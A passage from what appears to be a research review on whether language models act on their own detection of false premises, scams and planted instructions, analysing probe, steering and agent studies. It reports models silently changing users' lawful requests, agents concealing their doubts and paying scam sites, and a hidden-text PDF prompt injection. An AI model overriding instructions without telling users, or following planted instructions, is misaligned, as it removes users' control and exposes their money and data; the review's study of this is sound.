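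The researchers built a refusal direction from the output vectors of individual words, averaging those for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracting the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built a detection direction in the same way, from cautious openings ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") minus confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). This detection direction almost perfectly separated the hidden states for invented things from those for real ones. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. Another detection direction, the average hidden state for invented things minus the average for real ones, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

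Gemma's hidden state has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02, positive or negative. Galeone and colleagues consider 0.12 a weak but real alignment because the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and barely changed when Gemma was instruction-tuned.

The word lists could produce this value by themselves. "I" is on the positive side of both lists and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors for different words were unrelated and equally long, the ten words in one list and eight in the other would give a cosine of

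(1 + 1 − 1) / √(10 × 8) ≈ 0.11.

The cosine of 0.12 may therefore reflect the choice of words more than how the model handles invented names. That would also explain why the value hardly varied between models that behaved very differently. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented thing.

Llama answered the questions about real things, so information about which things were invented must have affected its refusals, though not directly through the direction that Galeone and colleagues measured. This counts against their view that Llama is evidence that detection and action are separate.

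### Why the angle does not predict control

The researchers studied output format as a contrast. When asked for JSON data, Gemma always wrapped it in extra formatting marks unless told not to. Subtracting the vector for the formatting mark from the vector for an opening brace gave a direction that separated output with the marks from output without them. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the marks every time.

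The angle between the detection and control directions for format is 0° only because the same direction is used for both. When Galeone and colleagues built a separate detection direction for format from the hidden states, it was nearly perpendicular to the control direction. The angle was therefore about the same for format, which they could control easily, as for a behavior they could not, and they conclude that the angle doesn't predict how easily a behavior can be controlled.

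There is also no single detection direction to measure from. The two detection directions for invented names both separated the questions almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. This is possible because the hidden states of two groups can differ along many directions, and a classifier can use any of them. The two behaviors did differ in how well the direction that controlled the behavior could also detect it, with an AUROC of about 1 for the format direction and about 0.7 for the refusal direction.

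Adding the version of the detection direction built from words reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, and the model refused no real questions. When the version built from average hidden states was added instead, the model made up answers more often.

Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction toward refusal:

d(θ) = cos θ · d + sin θ · r⊥,

where r⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to d, scaled to length 1. A rotation of 15° keeps 97% of the detection direction and adds 26% of r⊥. On 30 obviously invented names, adding the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73%. On 30 more plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora, refusals rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions.

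The test on these questions compared the rotated direction only with no intervention, so it doesn't show that the rotation helped. In a preliminary test on 20 easier inventions, the model refused 60% with no intervention, 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, so the two directions differed by one question.

### Detectors that do control refusal

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports a detector in Gemma 2 2B that does affect refusal. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. One feature was active when the prompt contained a name unfamiliar to the model. Strengthening it made the model refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Removing it greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence because it shows that the model's ordinary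 refusals depended on the feature.

Galeone and colleagues also amplified a feature that responded to unfamiliar names, by a factor of up to 50, but refusals did not change. The same model can therefore have one readable feature that affects refusal and another that doesn't. If altering one signal doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still be using another.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, also found that several directions can have the same effect. On Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei obtained one refusal direction from a probe, another from a sparse autoencoder, and a third by searching directly for a vector that made refusal openings likely. The three directions were 50° to 81° apart, yet adding any of them made most wrong answers begin like a refusal ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). A probe that separated refusals from wrong answers as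 well as any other direction had the weakest effect on what the model wrote.

Only about a third of these responses were refusals; the others went on to give an answer. Kazei got the same proportion by starting the response with a refusal's opening word and leaving the hidden state unchanged. In this model, the added direction seems to have determined the first word without making the model more uncertain about what followed. Scoring only the first word would have made the control look nearly complete.

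### The right word behind a wrong answer

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), Davide and Collovà looked for correct answers inside a model that had accepted a falsehood. They gave Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, falsehoods about 25 facts, each in five kinds of prompt. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. Eighteen of these errors came from prompts that took the falsehood for granted, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". The other four kinds of prompt caused between one and four errors each.

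The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from a middle layer into words the model could later output. For 25 of the 29 errors, the correct word ranked in the top ten in at least one of the layers they examined. This shows that the model contained the relevant knowledge, but not that it had detected the error. A mention of the capital of France could make "Paris" rank highly even if the model had not detected that London was wrong.

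Davide and Collovà then removed directions from the hidden states in layers 19 to 29 while the model answered these 25 prompts again. To remove a direction v of length 1, they replaced each hidden state h with h − (h·v)v, which leaves the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged. One of the directions came from a probe they had trained on 640 other prompts to tell true premises from false ones.

| Direction removed | Answers changed, of 25 | Answers corrected, of 25 |
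|---|---|---|
| False word | 22 | 11 |
| True word | 12 | 0 |
| Unrelated word | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 7 | 0 |
| Probe | 3 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that a probe can read a concept that does not control what the model says. But the successful intervention may have only stopped the model from saying the false word. If the model can't say "London", "Paris" is a likely second choice. When the researchers removed the direction of the true word from 116 correct answers, the word disappeared from 99 of them. One of the altered answers described the painter of the Mona Lisa as "an Italian artist named Italian painter".

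The probe result is also hard to interpret, because the researchers removed the probe's direction on prompts the model had already answered wrongly. Removing information that a premise is false should make the model more likely to accept the premise if it was using that information, and otherwise have no effect, so in neither case would the removal correct a wrong answer. A better test would remove the direction on the 96 prompts where the model had resisted the falsehood and check whether the model began to accept it.

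The probe was also least accurate in the layers where the intervention took place, at about 61% compared with 77% at layer 10. Even at layer 10, it wrongly flagged 4 of 20 prompts with true premises. The three changed answers are therefore weak evidence that Minerva fails to use a signal about false premises.

### Causal questions that contradict common sense

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used 80 questions about cause and effect that a model should answer from the prompt rather than from its background knowledge. The evidence in each question contradicts common sense, as in one set in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The study raises the same question of whether a model uses information that a probe can read, although it doesn't test whether models detect unreliable input.

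A probe trained only on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense was then tested on the other 80 questions. In models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own "Yes" or "No" was right 35% to 52.5% of the time. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored at least 30 points lower, so the real probe's accuracy did not come only from fitting a classifier to many numbers.

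Ding and Zhang tested in three ways whether Qwen2.5-7B used the direction:

- They removed it and compared the model's predictions for 30 pairs of prompts with cause and effect swapped. The difference between the two predictions shrank by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.
- They pushed the hidden state along the direction. Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.
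- They replaced the whole hidden state at the last position with one from a matching question that agreed with common sense. This corrected 57% of the 42 answers the model had got wrong.

The first test suggests that the model uses the direction, but the test's prompts agreed with common sense, so it can't show whether the model used the direction on the questions where its answers and the probe disagreed. In the third test, the replacement state came from near the end of the network, where it may already have contained the other question's answer.

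Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also depended on the form of the question. It was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% of the time when it chose between options showing arrows in opposite directions. The model could evidently use some of the causal information, but the two formats may not test the same thing. An arrow from smoking to cancer would be correct even if smoking prevented cancer, but the answer to "Does smoking cause cancer?" would then be no.

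Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's original labels were partly tied to the format of the questions, and they treat a later set of controls as better evidence. The controls had 24 items of each of six types, designed to separate a direct cause from a mere association. On Qwen-14B, the probe and the model's spoken answers were both right on every item, so the gap between them disappeared in one of the best-controlled comparisons. They report that spoken answers still stayed near 50% in a smaller test that varied the causal vocabulary. A probe trained on one phrasing averaged only 67% accuracy on other phrasings.

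### Signals that have some effect

Some signals have a partial effect on behavior. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing the probe's direction changed 18% of the model's answers.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to find which parts of the direction mattered. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed about 6% of answers. Removing 16 features that both aligned with the probe and influenced the output changed 12%, and removing random features changed about 1%. A probe can therefore give heavy weight to features that the model barely uses. The removals also did not make the model more honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from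 40% to 33%.

A gap between a probe and a model's output can also come from comparing different kinds of score. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a gap of 53 percentage points in a Qwen model that had to identify hazardous cases. The gap appears to be the difference between the probe's AUROC of 98.2% and the model's detection rate of 45% (65 hazards detected and 79 missed). Only the detection rate depends on a threshold, so a model could rank the cases perfectly and still miss more than half the hazards.

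Changing the threshold by altering the model's internal activity may be difficult. The paper's most successful steering method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but disrupted 4 of the 65 correct detections. Another method corrected none, although the researchers had found 3,695 features associated with hazards.

The strength of an intervention also matters. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear classifier recovered the true answer perfectly in situations where the model never gave it, but small pushes to the hidden state along the classifier's direction had no consistent effect. The largest push was 8.6% of the hidden state's typical size, so the model might still have responded to a larger one. But strong pushes can damage other abilities, as the steering by Zixuan Chen and colleagues did.

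### When a model settles on complying

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, studied models that follow planted instructions against their assigned role. The experiment uses commands rather than false information, but it separates detection from action layer by layer. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect whether a prompt contained such an instruction with at least 80% accuracy at all 36 layers.

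The researchers then took runs in which the model had complied and replaced its hidden state at the end of the prompt with the average from runs in which it had resisted. This had little effect before layer 19, but in later layers it usually made the model resist. At the best layer, it did so in 77% to 92% of cases across the main tests. The researchers interpret this to mean that models detect the instruction in early layers and determine their response in later ones.

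This method would probably find a late effect even if the early signal mattered. The researchers changed the hidden state at only one position, so after an early replacement, later layers could still get the instruction from the rest of the prompt. The early probe may also have mostly detected typical wording. When the researchers disguised the wording, a detector at the first layer caught only 13% of the instructions, while one at layer 24 caught all of them. Replacing the hidden state also worked best at layer 24. Detection that doesn't depend on wording may therefore arise much closer to where the model chooses its response, although a late probe may partly be detecting the response the model is about to give.

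The most convincing comparison used prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted. At layer 24, inserting the average state from runs where the model resisted raised the chance of resistance from 57% to 93%. Inserting the average state from runs where it complied barely changed it, at 54%, and a random vector of the same size lowered it to 15%. Since the prompts were the same, their content can't explain these differences.

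The effect was less reliable for instructions inside retrieved documents, which are closer to the other cases of unreliable input. On 600 such prompts, the average resisting state worked 43% of the time, the same as a random vector. In a pilot with 60 prompts, an average taken from simpler cases worked 95% of the time. Wen and colleagues also found weaker effects in reasoning models and in agents, where the choice to comply may develop over many generated tokens.

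### What a probe can learn by itself

A successful probe may be detecting the wording of a prompt instead of the model's assessment of it. In the experiment by Galeone and colleagues, the length of the vector that represents a name before the model's first layer separated invented names from real ones with 83% accuracy, although the model had not yet processed anything. Their detectors also separated obscure real things from common ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model tracks how well it knows them, but the rarity of the names could produce the same result.

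Kazei tested this objection by comparing the hidden-state probe with the best of several classifiers trained only on features of the question, such as its words, length and topic. In predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer, the probe beat that classifier by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance variation. In predicting whether Qwen would answer correctly, the hidden state added only 2.4 points.

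Qwen's refusals also depended on a rather crude cue. All 147 were responses to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. It refused none of the 156 questions about earlier events that it got wrong. Predicting these refusals with a probe therefore does not show that the model detects when it lacks an answer.

Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a trained probe may also compute something that the model never computes. If the hidden state contains a name and a date separately, a probe can learn to combine them into a judgment that a document is false, even if no part of the model combines them. Testing a probe on new topics helps, because a rule learned from one set of questions may fail on another. When Kazei moved probes between three sets of questions, the probes for Llama kept about 81% of their margin over always guessing the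 more common outcome, while those for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs.

Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Ding and Zhang tested models of up to 72 billion and Wen and colleagues up to 32 billion, but both did their most detailed work on smaller ones. Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. For example, Gemma 2-9B had almost the same cosine as the 2-billion-parameter version but resisted the steering that worked on the smaller model.

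Training can change the connection between detection and action even when a model's size stays the same. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B away from its own answer and toward the one a probe had read from its internal activity. Early in training, this corrected 3 of 324 errors. By the end, it corrected 174 of 271, while steering in a random direction corrected 21. The probe had also become more accurate, which accounts for some of the improvement.

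### What would show that detection causes behavior

To show that a model acts on its detection of unreliable documents, a researcher could start with pairs of documents that match in topic, style and length but differ in reliability. A probe of the model's internal activity should distinguish the reliable documents from the unreliable ones better than a classifier given only the text, including on new topics and phrasings. The researcher could then strengthen and weaken the signal that the probe measures.

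Removing the signal should make the model act on unreliable documents it would otherwise have declined, and adding it when the documents are sound should make the model check or decline them. The changes should stay within the signal's normal range, and random directions of the same size should have much less effect. Researchers should score the complete response or action, since a model can open with a refusal and then answer anyway. The experiments with the unfamiliar-name feature in *Do I Know This Entity?* come closest to this design because they both remove and add the feature, but they concern what the model knows about a name, not whether a document is reliable.

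The researcher could also measure how much of the model's caution depends on the signal. Suppose the model acts on 90% of sound documents and 40% of unreliable ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. While the model reads each unreliable document, the researcher sets the signal to the value it has for the matching sound document. If the model then acts on 80% of the unreliable documents, the difference falls to 10 points, so changing the signal removed 80% of the original difference.

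A model with a complete monitoring-control gap would act on 90% of both unreliable and sound documents, leaving no difference to explain. The researcher could then raise the signal for unreliable documents to the highest level it normally reaches. If the model began to decline those documents but still acted on sound ones, its behavior could depend on the signal, and its response criterion was probably too lax. If nothing changed, that signal probably doesn't control the action, though another might.

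## Evidence from web agents and current frontier models

The models whose internal activity researchers have altered are mostly small, and researchers wrote most of the conversations for the experiments. Larger commercial models, including Gemini-3.6-Flash and GPT-5.1, have also acted against their own judgment in such tests. Further evidence comes from web-browsing agents, an altered school quiz, and tests on ordinary business tasks.

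### Agents that suspect a scam

In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) sent web agents to 91 fake websites with a user's personal data, including a social security number, a payment card and a password. The agents ran on four models, in about 7,500 sessions, with four levels of guidance: none, a one-line privacy reminder, a checklist of signs of phishing (tricking people into giving up personal data), and an instruction to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which critical data reached the attacker.

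| Model | No guidance | Reminder | Checklist | Stop and consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.5 | 36.4 | 19.1 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.0 | 47.7 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.3 | 83.8 | 81.4 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1 | 81.8 | 68.5 | 60.7 |
| All four | 72.7 | 62.4 | 51.9 | 49.4 |

A separate language model judged whether each agent had called the site suspicious in its reasoning. Under the strongest guidance, agents submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions where they had voiced suspicion and 66.1% of sessions where they had not. Before running the experiment, Roy and colleagues decided that a submission rate of 10% or less after voiced suspicion would disprove their claim that recognizing an attack doesn't reliably stop an agent.

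Agents must have voiced suspicion in about 55% of sessions for these two rates to average 49.4%. About 20% of all sessions therefore ended in disclosure with voiced suspicion, and about 30% without it. Those 30% would still have ended in disclosure even if every agent that voiced suspicion had stopped.

Roy and colleagues call the 30-point difference between the two rates a "detection-action gap", but a larger difference means stronger coupling between detection and action. If suspicion had always stopped the agents, the difference would have been 66 points. The corresponding gamma of 0.55 indicates partial coupling. Some of the connection may have another cause, such as how crude the fake was.

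Some of the suspicion also came too late. Llama 4 Scout wrote that it strongly suspected a scam only after it had submitted a social security number and card details. If the 35.9% includes sessions like this one, it overstates how often agents ignored a doubt they already had.

The agents leaked nothing on ten genuine sites that asked for the same information. Roy and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents weren't filling in every form, but they define a leak as critical data reaching an attacker. A genuine site has no attacker, so the zero may follow from the definition. The rate at which agents completed the genuine forms would be a better test of whether they were cautious on every site.

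### Newer agents on rebuilt scam sites

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models and also measured how often they completed genuine tasks. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam websites so that a sign of the fraud appeared before the agent could pay or submit anything. One rental site, for example, asks for a $150 deposit to a private owner and states that the deposit doesn't count toward the rent. The researchers built 53 genuine sites in the same way. In one run, the agent received an ordinary request, such as booking the rental. In a separate run, the agent had to explore the site and say whether it was a scam. The table shows the results as percentages.

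| Model | Went ahead on scam sites | Stopped and warned the user | Completed genuine tasks | Recognized scams when asked | Called genuine sites scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 79 | 94 | 96 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18 | 79 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18 | 81 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 76 | 100 | 99 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 72 | 96 | 99 | 2 |
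| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35 | 65 | 100 | 98 | 6 |

The agents usually stopped on scam sites, and general caution doesn't explain this because they completed nearly all the genuine tasks. Models that recognized more scams when asked did not reliably act more safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 recognized the fewest scams but was among the safest during tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognized 98% and went ahead on scam sites most often. When asked, the agents identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them, but this doesn't show that they had noticed the fraud during the task.

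The agents' remarks during the task are better evidence. Agents went ahead on a scam site in 492 episodes, and in 220 of these (45%) they had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent noted that a site required a 200-ruble payment to release a 100-ruble bonus, then paid. In the other 55%, the agents may have missed the problem or noticed it without writing it down.

Agents usually justified proceeding by citing the user's request, sometimes treating a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Most of the agents that stopped and warned the user said that the request did not authorize the site's terms. On 105 tasks, agents running on different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions. They seem to have detected the same problem but disagreed about what the user had authorized. Wu and colleagues caution that these are the agents' stated reasons, not established causes.

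The kind of request also mattered. After raising a concern, agents went ahead in 23% of payment episodes but in fewer than 1% of those involving credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Gemini-3.6-Flash showed a similar pattern with false notices. The older models that Roy and colleagues tested gave up such data far more often. Developers may have since trained their models to protect this data, but the two studies also used different sites and instructions.

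For three of the models, Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the request saying that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Agents then went ahead on scam sites 24 percentage points less often, and completed genuine tasks only 3 points less often. Telling them that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that they went ahead because they thought the sites were a harmless simulation.

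The agents rarely investigated their doubts. They visited an "About", terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 episodes in which they went ahead. They also often didn't tell the user about their concerns. Wu and colleagues looked at 220 episodes in which an agent raised a specific concern near the end and wrote a reply with its final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its replies.

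Several of the six are their developers' smaller, cheaper models. The strongest models did very well on *Agent Money Benchmark*, so the gap may be smaller in the best current models.

### A hidden quiz problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test of two assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, on an algebra quiz with five problems and an optional challenge. Each assistant was asked only to prepare a complete answer sheet. One version of the quiz PDF contained a sixth problem in hidden text, which software extracts but which doesn't appear on the page. The hidden text also included a request for the assistant to identify its provider and version, a request about a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*.

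Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly and noted that it was not part of the visible quiz. Claude said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex said it treated notes addressed to an AI as content, not as instructions. Neither assistant visibly followed the other hidden requests.

Howard argues that the hidden text changed the assistants' understanding of the assignment. They seem to have ignored requests that looked like commands to an AI and accepted one that looked like ordinary schoolwork. This is at most a mild example of a monitoring-control gap. Someone who asks for a complete answer sheet may want every problem in the file. The assistants' detection also affected what they wrote, because they told the user about the discrepancy, and a teacher who reads that note can delete the extra answer.

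The case shows that an assistant can notice hidden material and still act on it, but not how often this happens, because each assistant worked through each version only once. An assistant that solves the hidden problem in only 5% of runs could still have solved it in that one run. Repeated runs would give a rate, and a version with the sixth problem printed on the page would show whether hiding it made the assistants less likely to solve it.

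### What developers report about planted instructions

Developers publish the results of their own safety tests in system cards, reports that accompany new models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card for Claude Opus 5 reports that planted instructions succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

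Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, practically all attacks would have succeeded by then, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

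These success rates measure only what the model did. A model could resist an attack because it recognized the planted instruction, because it ignores every instruction in a web page, or because it never read the relevant part.

One of Anthropic's system cards covers false premises in a chapter on honesty and planted instructions in a chapter on agent safety. Because these are separate tests, their results can't show whether detecting a problem changes what the model does. To find out, a developer would have to record, for each attack, whether the model noticed the planted instruction and whether it followed it.

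### Confident answers without any stated doubt

Some current models give little sign of having detected a problem. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. Given 110 questions with a false premise, such as the existence of something that doesn't exist, the model declined to answer or challenged the premise 30.9% of the time. It answered the other 69.1% with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

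On ordinary factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 and did not separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47). A classifier using 15 features visible to users, such as an answer's length and hedging, did little better than chance (AUROC 0.55). Typical wrong answers gave no sign that the model had doubts and failed to act on them.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that the model fails to recognize when it shouldn't answer. However, it wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so it did respond differently to questions it should and shouldn't answer. The two rates give a d′ of about 2.0 and a criterion of about +1.5, which is a strong bias toward answering. The estimate is rough because 0.7% is a single question, but it is consistent with the model detecting more false premises than it challenged. Asking the model separately whether each premise was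 true would help settle this.

Disagreement among five sampled answers to the same question also predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on math problems. Software that withheld an answer when the samples disagreed cut confident answers to false premises from 75% to 3%, but it required more computation and withheld more answers. The disagreement doesn't prove that the model had recognized a false premise, since a model with no relevant fact to recall may guess differently each time.

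The model was too cautious on a different task, refusing to summarize 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, while three other small models refused none. Neither problem would have been visible in a single score for caution.

### Changing the work without saying so

A model can also act on a doubt it never mentions. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, writing a personnel policy or updating an internal software interface. A model passed if it wrote what the user asked for or kept its suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. AlShikh counted a silent override when the model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so.

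Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 overrode 29.7%. The next highest rates were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The 13 non-Claude models averaged 5.8%. In legal work, the two Claude models had a combined rate of 70.8%, compared with 19.9% for the others.

Counting only completed cases would raise the Claude rates to 46.3% and 35.8%. These figures imply that about 11 of Opus's responses and 25 of Fable's were missing or unusable. Each model also answered each request only once.

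AlShikh is a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Writer, which supplies its own language models to large businesses. Writer competes with the developers of some of the models in the study, so it could benefit commercially from a finding that their models disobey business instructions. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Replication is especially important here because deciding whether a draft weakens an instruction takes judgment.

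One experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) provides some separate support for this. Models spent ten turns helping a founder prepare to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of the 90 responses, only 9 provided the email without changing the decision, 45 withheld or refused it, and 36 provided an email that changed the decision to a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later.

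It is less clear that these models acted on a doubt. A model may add a protective clause to a contract out of habit, without judging the user's terms. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models on 65 overrides over four turns, they admitted in 75.4% of cases that they had substituted their own judgment. But models tend to concede when challenged, so these admissions are weak evidence of what happened during drafting. The requests were also legitimate, so doubting them did not necessarily mean detecting unreliable input.

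If the model did have a doubt, acting on it without telling the user is still a fault. Suppose a manager has agreed to pay a supplier within 30 days in return for a discount. The model has no information about the discount, considers the 30-day term risky, and writes 60 days in the contract. The manager can't correct a doubt that the model never expressed, and may send the contract without noticing the change, which could lose them the agreement. An open refusal would have delayed them by a few minutes.

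hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, makes a related argument about agents that lock users out of their own systems or write memory files to stop other agents from finishing a task. hadad argues that a model should refuse openly and leave any further measures to its provider. The same reasoning applies to a false document. A model that suspects an invoice contains the wrong amount should say so and ask, because replacing the amount with its own estimate would leave the user with another number that nobody has checked.

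Silent changes can also make a model look better than it is on a test that counts only harmful actions, because a model that changes a harmful instruction doesn't carry it out. Claude Opus 5.5, which refused every repeat payment in *Agent Money Benchmark*, had the highest rate of silent overrides in AlShikh's study. A readiness to act on its own judgment could explain both results. If so, training models to act on their doubts may produce more silent changes unless the training also rewards them for telling the user.

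## Attempts to connect detection to action from outside the model

Training models to act on their doubts may also teach them to change work silently. Developers can instead leave the model as it is and let separate software, called a gate, decide what happens. The gate applies a fixed rule to a signal from the model, such as a confidence rating or the output of a probe. The rule may let the answer through, withhold it, or send the question back with a different instruction. A gate intervenes only when the signal meets a set condition, whereas Kanaan and colleagues added their warnings to every conversation.

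### What a successful gate would show

A gate can also test for a monitoring-control gap. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions with a false premise and 90% of sound questions, and a probe gives the false-premise questions higher scores. If withholding every answer with a high score lowers the rate to 50% for false-premise questions but only to 80% for sound ones, the signal was good enough to act on, even though the model had answered both kinds equally often.

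An external gate can improve results even when the model already uses its own signal, because the gate may apply a better rule to that signal. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when its confidence was lower, with a natural cutoff at about 39%. When given a threshold, the model gave its confidence too little weight, so one extra point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the threshold. A gate could improve results here by correcting that weighting.

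The gate may also add knowledge that the model lacks. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, looked for answers that the retrieved documents did not support. They ran each finished answer, with its question and documents, through a separate "observer" model and trained a probe on the observer's activations. One probe worked for six answer-writing models, and leaving a model out of the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. The probe had no access to the answer-writing models' activations, so its success doesn't show that those models had detected anything.

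A researcher can narrow down the explanations by comparing a detection-based gate with a gate that intervenes just as often but at random, and with a classifier that uses only the text of the question.

### False premises in real questions

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, made both comparisons. The main questions came from CREPE, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum. About a quarter of them have a false premise. Wagner drew 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without, and gave them to five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters.

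The table shows how well different signals separated the two groups, with 0.5 again meaning no better than guessing.

| Signal | AUROC, lowest and highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the model's confidence in its answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
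| Classifier trained on the words of the question | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on the hidden state | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

The models were about as confident when answering questions with false premises as when answering sound ones. Asking about the premise helped tell the two groups apart a little in four of the models. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, put the probability that a question was sound at an average of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with a false premise. The hidden state separated the groups better than any of these outputs, but far from perfectly. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.73 that flags 35% of an evenly mixed set will flag about half of the questions with false premises and a fifth of the sound ones.

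The classifier trained on words tests whether the probe only picks up wording. On SelfAware, an older set of answerable and unanswerable questions, probes reached 0.97 to 0.99, but the word classifier also reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions tend to be philosophical and the others factual. On CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum, the word classifier reached only 0.59. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so some of what it learned carried over to differently worded questions. But the word classifier ignores word order, and a premise is often false because of how its words combine, so a better text classifier might score closer to the probe.

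### Challenging only the suspicious questions

Wagner then tested whether the probe could improve the responses of two of the models. Wagner added an instruction for the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The test used 120 questions with a false premise and 120 sound ones, none of them used to train the probe. A question counted as contested only if the response explicitly denied its premise. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model contested.

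| When the model received the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B, false | Llama-3.1-8B, sound | Qwen2.5-7B, false | Qwen2.5-7B, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| On a random 35% of questions | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| On the 35% the probe found most suspicious | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

When every question came with the instruction, the models objected to most of the false premises but also invented errors in sound questions, which is close to blanket caution. One response claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. The random gate reduced correct and mistaken objections in proportion, while the probe reduced the mistaken ones much more.

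By the published rates, the gate raised the precision of Llama's challenges, the share that hit a false premise, from 56% to 75%, although Wagner writes that precision roughly tripled. The ratio of right to wrong challenges rose from 1.3 to 3. The gate did more than make the models challenge fewer premises, because d′ also rose, from about 0.5 to 0.9 for Llama and from about −0.1 to 0.8 for Qwen.

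These figures come from a set in which half the questions had a false premise, whereas a quarter do in the full collection. Across 1,000 questions with the full collection's mix, Llama would contest 185 false premises and about 428 sound questions if it always received the instruction. With the gate at the same threshold, it would contest 105 of each, so half of its challenges would be mistaken, and it would miss the other 145 false premises.

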